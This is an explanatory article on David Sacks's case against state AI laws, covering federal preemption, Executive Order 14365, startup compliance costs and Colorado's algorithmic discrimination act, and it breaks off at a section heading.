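# David Sacks's arguments against state AI regulation

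## David Sacks, the state laws he opposed and the federal alternative

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who served as President Donald Trump's "AI and crypto czar" for roughly the first fourteen months of Trump's second term. He argues that Congress should set one national standard for AI and that states should not write their own rules. He says that complying with many state laws at once is costly for startups, that laws against algorithmic discrimination have an ideological slant, and that laws on the most powerful models are driven by exaggerated fear. State legislators, safety advocates and some AI companies have responded to each argument.

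Sacks trained as a lawyer at the University of Chicago, was an early executive at PayPal, co-founded the firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. In the White House he was a special government employee, a part-time status that lets outsiders keep their private work but limits them to 130 days of service. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he did not serve those days consecutively and that his term ended in March 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, a role already set out in Trump's early 2025 order restarting the council. According to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026), nearly all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies, and only one was a university scientist. The council advises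 but cannot make rules. In September 2026, CBS News still presented Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

### The state laws

Colorado's AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) is one of three laws that come up repeatedly in the dispute. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It required companies that build AI systems or use them for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", the law's term for unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by an AI system. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a milder law centered on notices to consumers.

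California's SB 53, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul sent it back that December with changes that made it almost identical to California's law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). She signed it later that month. Both are frontier safety laws; "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.

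### Preemption, and what is not preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one. Congress can specify which state laws must give way. If it doesn't, a court may still set aside a state law that it finds conflicts with a federal one, which lawyers call implied preemption. Congress can also set a federal "floor", which lets states be stricter, or a "ceiling", which does not.

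A moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not federal rules replace them. Congress would have to enact it, as with ordinary preemption, so both rest on the same legal power. A company freed from a state's reporting duty by ordinary preemption will usually owe some federal duty instead, but under a moratorium with no replacement rules it may owe none.

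A lawsuit is narrower. The Justice Department or a company asks a judge to strike down one state's law because the Constitution or an existing federal statute forbids it, and a victory leaves other states' laws in place. An executive order has even less power over the states because it only directs federal agencies. It can send government lawyers to court and, within the limits Congress has set, attach conditions to federal money, but it cannot repeal a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, said that companies still had to obey state AI laws unless a court or Congress intervened.

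### Two failures in Congress, then an executive order

House Republicans first tried a moratorium, adding a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill in May 2025. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Members of both parties had opposed it, as had Republican governors, some of whom had signed AI laws themselves.

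Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November Republicans in Congress were again seeking support for preemption language, which they hoped to add to the annual defense bill. A draft executive order leaked on November 20. The White House then apparently paused it while Congress made its second attempt, which also failed. On December 8 Trump and Sacks announced on social media that an order was coming, and Trump signed it on December 11 with Sacks standing beside him.

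Executive Order 14365 gave work to much of the federal government:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the text of *Executive Order 14365* (2025) in the Federal Register, the task force consults Sacks's office, among others, about which laws to attack.
- The secretary of commerce had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, in particular any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or compel disclosures that breach the First Amendment.
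- Commerce also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending internet service. The threatened part is the "non-deployment" money, which is left for uses other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs".
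- Sacks and Kratsios had to write a recommendation to Congress for a law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's. DLA Piper noted that the leaked draft had also criticized SB 53, but the White House dropped that passage before the signing.

Five days later, Sacks went on conservative host Hugh Hewitt's radio program. Hewitt told listeners that the president had preempted the states and asked whether Sacks had ever seen that done by executive order. Sacks corrected him, calling the order "more of a roadmap to the preemption" and saying the administration would eventually need a law from Congress (*David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, Hewitt, 2025). He added that the Justice Department could already sue states before the order, but that the order newly brought federal tools together behind one policy. He said the government would be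 selective about which state laws it challenged.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that same week that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Sacks agrees with him on this, but they disagree about whether Congress should eliminate those laws and how much pressure the executive branch may put on the states in the meantime.

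### What Sacks said the states would keep

At the signing, Sacks said the administration would not push back on state laws for children's safety, according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). He repeated this promise to Hewitt and also promised that communities would continue to decide for themselves whether to accept a data center. In a post on X shortly before the signing, he had also said that preemption would not apply to generally applicable state laws, such as fraud statutes, which bind everyone whether or not they use AI.

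Sacks told Hewitt that the order itself lists the areas where the government would not challenge the states. The order does list child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and a state's own purchase and use of AI. But Hendrix's account of the text shows that this list applies only to the recommendation to Congress, which "shall not propose preempting" such laws. It does not limit what the task force may litigate, so the promise not to sue rested on Sacks's word and on the judgment of whoever succeeded him.

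In August 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting Elon Musk's company xAI, which had sued to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, software that turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Such software is used on adults as well as children, so it is debatable whether the ban counts as a child safety law. But it is at least close to the kind of law that Sacks had said Washington would leave alone.

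### The framework and the draft bill

The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC replied the same day that the plan offered little protection and did much to promote dangerous systems. Less than a week later, Sacks was no longer AI czar. He had delivered the recommendations the order assigned to him, but Congress would still have to turn them into law.

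The first detailed bipartisan attempt came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft named the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left state laws on the use or deployment of AI in force. According to Trahan's office, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), California would lose its requirement that developers post summaries of their training data, along with part of a law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

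Despite its time limit, the draft was preemption rather than a moratorium, because it would have replaced state rules with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

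The draft addressed only some of Sacks's complaints. It clearly covered the frontier safety laws, but a law like Colorado's would have survived where it regulated the employer or lender using an AI system rather than the company that built it.

Safety groups still objected to the bill. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current minimum in state law into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI systems, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

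### What the order has produced

The litigation has yet to yield a ruling on whether a state may regulate AI. The Justice Department and xAI both went to court against Colorado's law, and Colorado rewrote it before any judge decided the matter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Minnesota filing supports a private company's suit, and it is unclear whether the task force had a hand in it. (A second Justice Department task force, which Dille described in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), coordinates enforcement in cases involving AI and has a different job.)

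On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of a statute, and a court would still have to accept that interpretation before any state law was invalidated.

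The broadband condition, the conditions on other grants and the communications commission's proceeding all depend on the Commerce Department's list, which was due on March 11, 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* described that date as the first real test of how far the administration would go. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Rep. Nick Langworthy of New York lobbied the department in a letter about its review, and S&P Global reported that the letter proposed the RAISE Act as a target. There is no clear sign that the department published the list.

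The broadband notice missed its March date as well. On June 30 Arielle Roth, who heads the agency in charge of the money, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on linking it to state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She promised guidance on the funds that summer. In early September, with $21 billion still in the program, the agency said that more guidance was not coming right away, Neenan reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). In late September six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Roth said she was going slowly to make sure the money is well spent, so the AI condition may not be causing the delay. Still, a state weighing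 a new AI law can't know whether the law will cost it a share of the money.

The evidence is mixed on whether the threat has worked without being carried out. DLA Piper suggested that Hochul's narrowing of the RAISE Act on the day of the order might be an early case of a state pulling back. But Levy found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) that states were regulating AI more and more six months after the order. Lawmakers had replaced some of their broadest bills with narrower ones on chatbots and children, AI in the workplace, and catastrophic risk. Levy attributed that retreat largely to governors who thought the earlier bills were too hard on the industry, and governors had been vetoing such bills before Trump signed the order.

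### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, where incoming committee leaders are already arguing over whether a special AI panel would take away their jurisdiction.

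Obernolte and Trahan now have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As written, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, or state procurement. These exemptions are close to the ones Sacks had promised. On November 19, though, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported, which would override state laws only if they were less protective than the federal one. California could then keep adding duties for developers, and companies would still have to track every state with stricter rules.

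Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that new AI legislation must also survive the veto of the Trump administration, which prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

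## The argument against fifty different sets of state rules

On December 8, 2025, three days before Trump signed the executive order, Sacks defended it in a post on X titled "One Rulebook for AI". Republicans were among the critics he had to answer. He told them that the order was neither an "AI amnesty" nor an "AI moratorium" and that it dealt with "a question of jurisdiction", according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). He made much the same case to Bloomberg on December 12 and to Hewitt four days later. It has five premises:

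1. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. That makes AI interstate commerce, which the Constitution's authors meant the federal government to regulate.
2. The states are producing many regimes that often contradict each other.
3. Large companies can afford to comply with all of them, but startups can't.
4. Almost all the major AI companies are in California, so California's rules become everyone's rules.
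5. The burden could cost America the AI race with China.

For startups to gain from the single federal standard that Sacks wants, it would also have to be lighter than the rules it replaced.

### How many laws bind AI developers

Sacks wrote that states had introduced more than 1,200 bills and enacted over 100. Those totals are about right. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a tally by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counted 1,136 bills introduced in 2025 and 136 enacted by late November. But the firm defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include study committees, school budgets, self-driving cars and laws meant to attract AI investment.

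Of the 136 laws, 110 impose no duties on private companies that build or use AI. Sixty-five of those deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them, and 19 bind only government bodies. The other 26 laws do impose such duties, and MultiState lists ten of them as applying to developers. Six of the ten are narrow rules about companion chatbots or software that poses as a health professional. Oregon's, for instance, bars anything that isn't human from using certain nursing titles. The four broad ones are a Texas law against building AI for purposes such as encouraging self-harm, a California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for the harm it caused, a California rule on hidden labels in AI-generated content, and SB 53.

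Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached a similar result using a different method. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills* (2025), he estimated that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. That leaves roughly 60 bills in every thousand. He also estimated that about 80 percent of state bills fail, so about a dozen of those 60 would become law. Even Dean Ball, then an official in Trump's science office, said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

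The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, published the most direct reply to Sacks. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in 12 states, that regulate developers or deployers (companies that use AI systems in their business). He concluded that the states largely share the same concerns and are not going in fifty directions.

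Hayden's numbers are a good answer to "fifty regimes", but states with the same concerns can still impose different duties. He notes that the laws define "high risk" differently. Under Texas law, a disparate impact (a worse outcome for a protected group) is not enough to prove intentional discrimination, while Colorado's 2024 law also covered unlawful impact. A company can satisfy both by following the stricter law, but it still has to identify the difference and plan for it. More than 200 lawmakers and other participants from 45 states joined a working group that tries to agree on common definitions, according to Pluribus News' *Opposition to AI regulation is getting louder*.

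Sacks's premise is more accurate as a forecast than as a description of current law. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reported one tally of more than 1,500 bills under consideration in the states in 2026, on top of over 100 existing laws in 40 states. Most of those bills will fail too, but the number of laws that impose real duties is likely to grow.

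### What the laws cost startups

In a Bloomberg interview that Insurance Journal carried, Sacks said that complying with fifty states' rules "will be hard for small companies and startups". The most detailed case for this comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in startups and lobbied for the executive order alongside OpenAI and Google. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, point out that a big company may have hundreds of lawyers while a startup often has no general counsel. Each safety protocol or impact assessment then takes people and money away from the startup's product.

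Their one measurement comes from a study of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. The study found that small companies' profits fell 12 percent after the law took effect, compared with less than 5 percent for large companies. But the GDPR is a single set of rules, so the study can't measure the added effect of fifty different sets. It is evidence that a demanding law hurts small companies more than large ones, which would count equally against a demanding federal AI law. The GDPR also applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers.

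Perault and Ramaswamy offer no comparable figure for state AI laws. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, writes that he has seen no systematic evidence that such laws have materially slowed innovation (Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). There has been little time to collect such evidence. Colorado's first law never took effect, so the job-loss estimate its opponents cite is a projection.

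Weinberg argues that compliance is "a rounding error" for the few frontier companies that SB 53 covers, and that the laws reaching smaller companies mostly require notices and transparency. He grants that keeping track of many states' rules has a real cost, but he considers that cost only for frontier companies. A startup bears some of that burden even where no law applies to it, because it has to read the laws, or pay a lawyer to read them, to find out whether they apply. So Sacks is probably right that the burden falls more heavily on small companies. Nobody has shown how heavy it is or whether it has stopped anyone from building anything.

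### Fifty rulebooks or California's

In the same answer to Hewitt, Sacks warned of companies filing reports in fifty states and of California's laws becoming "de facto" law for the whole country. These warnings are in tension, because California isn't setting the national rule if every state insists on its own version. If every company follows California instead, there is only one set of rules, and the objection is to who wrote them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treated the two outcomes as alternatives when he testified to Congress. He argued that America would not have led the world in digital technology under "50 State Computer Bureaus or even just one hypothetical California Computer Commission" (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

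The two can be combined if California sets the base and other states build on it. A national company would then have to meet the strictest version of each rule. That would be much less than fifty times the work, but it would grow whenever a state added something. The frontier safety laws have developed roughly this way. New York has a near copy of SB 53, and Illinois legislators borrowed from both states and added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies, as Levy reported. California also accounts for five of the ten developer laws on MultiState's 2025 list.

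Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, builds on the point about California with an argument about consent. A laboratory trains one model for the whole country, so a state that controls the training also controls what people elsewhere can use, and those people can't vote its legislators out. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he would leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress and let states regulate how people use the models. His argument would apply even if California were the only state with an AI law.

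Sacks pointed to California's influence when answering Republican governors who opposed the order. Florida's Ron DeSantis worried that states without regulatory power could not adequately protect their citizens or free speech, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship. Sacks replied in his post that red states' attempts to protect conservatives from bias would have "limited effectiveness" while blue states had the most market power. He told Hewitt that he had held a call with governors and their staffs to explain the order, and that Trump was the only elected official who could protect red states from California.

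His answer should appeal to a state that wants fewer rules. But a governor who wants his own rules would lose them under preemption, just as California would, unless Congress exempted them. Hayden accepts that some preemption is normal but prefers the approach of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Her draft bill would let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers. Levy found that Republican state legislators were among the sponsors of the 2026 bills, and the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously.

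### Interstate commerce and the pork case

Sacks is right that AI is interstate commerce, but that means only that Congress may regulate it. States routinely regulate goods and services from other states. When Congress has not acted, the dormant Commerce Clause limits what states can do. Courts have drawn this doctrine from the Constitution's grant of this power to Congress. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The second rule is known as the Pike test, after a 1970 case. Courts have also struck down laws that control transactions wholly outside the state, though some commentators now regard this as one factor within the Pike test.

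The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, and producers complained that the ban forced farmers in other states to change their methods. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that producers could convert all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and that the cost of complying did not by itself make the law unconstitutional. But Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices thought the burden was serious, citing a 9.2 percent price increase and effects on farmers who might never sell in California. Six of the nine justices wanted to keep the Pike test.

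Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the choices that pork producers have. A developer that releases an open model, which anyone can download, cannot keep it out of New York. A company with a free chatbot has no price to raise. A safety protocol covers the whole model, so a developer can't write one for a single state. Frazier adds that models trained to meet different states' requirements will differ from each other, whereas a pig raised under California's rules is still a pig. Training a model can take months and a great deal of computing power, so a laboratory can't train a separate one for each state.

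SB 53 mostly requires documents. Frazier's comparison would be persuasive against a law that dictated how to train a model, but under SB 53 a developer can train the same model as before, publish its safety framework once and send the state its risk assessments. Where a state restricts what a chatbot may tell its users, a company can often adjust the product after training, for users in that state. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the Supreme Court has recently recognized that modern platforms can tailor their services to local law, and that the executive order relies on outdated assumptions about uniform technology. The point about open models is harder for the states to answer, because developers lose control over where people use those models.

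Commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that the laws named in the order and the best-known frontier safety laws would probably survive a challenge of this kind. It allows that the government could defeat some other state law, such as one that favored in-state developers. The Yale Journal on Regulation published an argument that may be more useful to Sacks. On this view the Constitution commits to Congress the question of whether state AI laws interfere too much with national policy, and judges may have no workable standard for deciding it. That supports his call for a federal statute but weakens the lawsuits, for which he told Hewitt that interstate commerce would supply one of the two best arguments. (The other was the First Amendment.)

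### The race with China

Sacks told Hewitt that whoever falls behind in AI may find it hard to catch up, because technology races reward the biggest ecosystem. Developers write software for the platform with the most users, the users stay for the software, and the world could end up on Chinese technology. This explains why losing would matter, but it doesn't show that state laws make losing more likely. They would do so only if they delayed or weakened American models, and SB 53 does not make developers wait for approval. Sacks also said in the interview that America was ahead, even though states had enacted 235 AI-related laws in the previous two years, by MultiState's count. He could fairly reply that the laws he feared most had not yet taken effect.

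His critics have mostly attacked the premise by pointing to his support for selling American AI chips to China. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* argued that it is inconsistent to favor selling China advanced chips while opposing regulation on the grounds that America has to beat China. In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025) called China "a useful bogeyman" that Washington forgets when technology companies want to sell there.

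Sacks defended chip sales to China by telling Hewitt that Nvidia's H200, the chip then at issue, was no longer a leading one. He argued that selling it would take revenue from Huawei, China's main chipmaker, and keep Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software. He thought Beijing understood this, because it appeared to be refusing the chips. The two positions are compatible if older chips do little for China's best models. If they help a lot, the sales would probably do more to narrow America's lead than a reporting duty in California would. Sacks said people would always disagree about where to draw the line between leading and lagging chips.

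Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on SB 53, questioned whether everything the companies are building is part of the race. He told The New Republic that some of the companies lobbying hardest against state laws, such as Meta, were making endless feeds of AI video rather than focusing on AI that matters for national security.

### Whether one federal rule would be lighter

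Some of Sacks's opponents would also prefer national rules. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, said in early 2025 that a patchwork of state laws was "less than ideal" but that the administration had no interest in acting. The White House has since asked Congress for a law, and members of both parties have drafted bills, so his complaint now applies more to Congress than to the administration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected that the December order shields AI companies. Lawmakers in both parties had also worried about blocking state laws without a federal standard, according to *Trump's AI executive order promises 'one rulebook'*.

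Weinberg goes further and calls the patchwork "a feature, not a bug". He points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began, and he thinks AI is too big and fast-moving for one body to regulate even if Congress improved. Independent legislatures can try several ideas at once while federal law sets a minimum standard. If Sacks is right about California, this works less well for rules on the biggest developers, because a company that follows California's rules everywhere gives other states no different results to compare. Employers and hospitals can follow rules on using AI state by state, so the approach works better there.

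Events in 2026 tested the idea that federal control would be light. After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, the White House considered reviewing frontier models for up to 90 days before release. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI and could slow American laboratories, and that Trump weakened the plan. The order he signed on June 2 set up a "voluntary" review of up to 30 days and disclaimed mandatory licensing. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* still saw it as a significant loss for Sacks's side and groundwork for a licensing regime.

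Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from the public. The models returned on July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble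 to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, whereas startups can read SB 53. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

These federal actions were not the standard Sacks had asked for, and he resisted some of them. They preempted no state laws, so developers faced federal control on top of state rules. They show that an administration committed to light regulation could impose far heavier requirements than California's within months of being frightened by a model. Withdrawing a product from the market burdens its developer more than publishing a safety plan does.

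Sacks himself now warns about federal power. On the *All-In* podcast of November 7, 2026, days after Democrats won Congress, he predicted that they would create a federal AI department and a censorship regime. He later argued at the TomorrowX Summit in Austin that a department that had to approve every model would slow America down and let the government put pressure on what AI can say. The pseudonymous blogger Sundance (2026) posted the talk with approval in *The Federal Dept of AI?*. Sacks had told Hewitt a year earlier that he leaned against a new agency and would rather have existing ones handle AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration in drug development.

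Sacks can oppose such a department and still want preemption, if Congress passes a light standard and gives no agency the power to approve models. But a later Congress could amend that standard after the states had already lost their own laws. In December 2025, MRC Free Speech America reported that some in the states feared a future Democratic administration could take over a federal AI standard and use it against them.

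## The argument that algorithmic discrimination laws impose ideological bias

Sacks argues that Colorado's AI Act would have pushed developers to make their models less truthful for the sake of diversity, an objection that would apply even if no other state had a law on AI. On the *All-In* podcast in October 2025, he said the only way he saw to comply was "to build in a new DEI layer", MeriTalk reported. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) The layer would keep a model from producing answers that could leave a protected group worse off, which Sacks described as a return to "woke AI".

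He laid out the argument on the television program *Kudlow* that December, according to Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. He said Colorado had made it illegal for an AI model to create a disparate impact. The state held the developer liable as well as the business that made the decision, he said, although a developer can't know all the ways its model will be used. He argued that developers would therefore add the DEI layer, and that forcing them to do so raised "very serious First Amendment concerns".

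Trump's December order made a similar but more cautious charge, that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results". The order's instruction to the Federal Trade Commission about "truthful outputs" rests on the same idea. If a state makes a developer change a model's true answer, the developer is arguably deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids.

### What the act counted as discrimination

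A hiring test can have a disparate impact even if it treats everyone alike on its face and the employer meant no harm. Federal employment law has recognized disparate-impact claims since a Supreme Court decision in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but may still lose if it refused to use an equally good test with less impact.

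The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which using AI "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Sacks's summary left out the word "unlawful". The natural reading is that the act took its standard from existing discrimination laws, so an impact that an employer could justify under those laws would not count. The word was already in the introduced bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), but that version had a looser test, covering any system that "materially increases the risk" of an unlawful impact.

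The act did not say which laws decide what is unlawful, and some employment lawyers read it more broadly. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024) called it a "nightmare" law that went beyond current state and federal civil rights laws. It did add duties that applied before anyone had suffered discrimination. When Governor Polis, a Democrat, signed the act, he noted that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to reconsider that. So Sacks was right that a company could breach the act without meaning to discriminate, but wrong that every disparate impact would have been illegal.

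### Which systems and companies it covered

Most of the act applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in making one. The act listed eight areas for such decisions: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

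Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but the developer's duty covered only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. This limit answers much of Sacks's question about how a developer could know every use. A company that sold software for sorting warehouse stock would not have breached this duty just because a customer secretly used it to sort job applicants.

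The answer is weaker for general-purpose models. Whether a system was high-risk depended on what it did in use, not on what its developer had built it for. Musk's company xAI said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its chatbot Grok met the definition because people use it for consequential decisions, such as when recruiters screen résumés or mortgage brokers process applications. A company in that position could not easily call those uses unforeseeable, and it would have owed its business customers documentation about them.

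The act exempted chatbots that only gave information or recommendations, provided they had a use policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. This condition was the closest the act came to regulating chatbot output, but it had little effect because a chatbot that played no part in a consequential decision was not high-risk anyway.

### A hiring tool and a historical portrait

Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a Colorado employer with 500 workers. The tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The second group's pass rate is 0.67 of the first's, which is below the "four-fifths" ratio (0.8) that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible disparate impact. The act itself set no ratio. It would have required this of the two companies:

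| | Software company (developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool is in use | Give the employer a summary of the training data, the known limits and the tests for discrimination; post a public summary of how it manages the risk | Adopt a risk-management program, assess the tool's impact and tell applicants that AI will play a part |
| When the tool helps reject someone | Nothing further owed to the applicant | Give the main reasons, let the applicant correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if feasible |
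| Each year | Keep the public summary accurate | Repeat the assessment and check for algorithmic discrimination |
| On discovering algorithmic discrimination | Tell the attorney general and known customers within 90 days | Tell the attorney general within 90 days |

None of these duties would have required the tool to pass equal numbers from each group, but the gap would have been a reason to investigate. If the tool marked people down for living far from the office, and distance was irrelevant to the work, the company could remove that factor, which might shrink the gap and would make the tool more accurate. If the tool measured a skill the job required, and the employer could prove it, the gap could be lawful and the scores could stay the same.

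Sacks's worry is most plausible when a company isn't sure what it could prove. The company might decide it was safest to pass 48 people from the second group instead of 40, which would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8, without checking whether the original scores were accurate. That would be a DEI layer in a fairly literal sense. But since 1991 federal law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so an employer who did this could be sued. A developer who kept retraining the tool until the gap closed would be harder to catch.

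If someone asked a chatbot for a portrait of George Washington and it drew a Black man, no one would lose a job, a loan or a place at college because of the picture. The act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination therefore would not have applied, whether or not the picture was accurate. At most, the company would have had to tell the user that they were dealing with an AI, if that wasn't obvious.

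### The "black George Washington"

Something close to this happened in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founders and other historical figures as people of various races. Google stopped the model from generating images of people and admitted that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without accounting for cases where that made no sense.

In 2025, Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts blamed "woke AI", such as the black George Washington, on the Biden administration's AI policy and on a network of AI safety donors and companies that they said included Anthropic. The evidence doesn't support this. Google made the mistake on its own, and no law required it to diversify its pictures. The safety groups were campaigning about catastrophic risks and had no evident interest in the race of people in generated images. Colorado's act can't have been the cause either,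 because Polis signed it three months after the Gemini episode.

The example works better as an analogy. It shows that a developer trying to avoid bias can add a crude correction that makes a model's output false, and that the correction can affect cases nobody had in mind. Something similar could happen if retraining a general-purpose model to make it safer for screening résumés changed its answers on other subjects. But a hiring score is a prediction about someone who hasn't started the job, so it can't be checked against the record when it's made, as a portrait of Washington can. If the prediction was already skewed against one group, correcting it would make it more truthful.

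### The sponsor's defense and the governor's doubts

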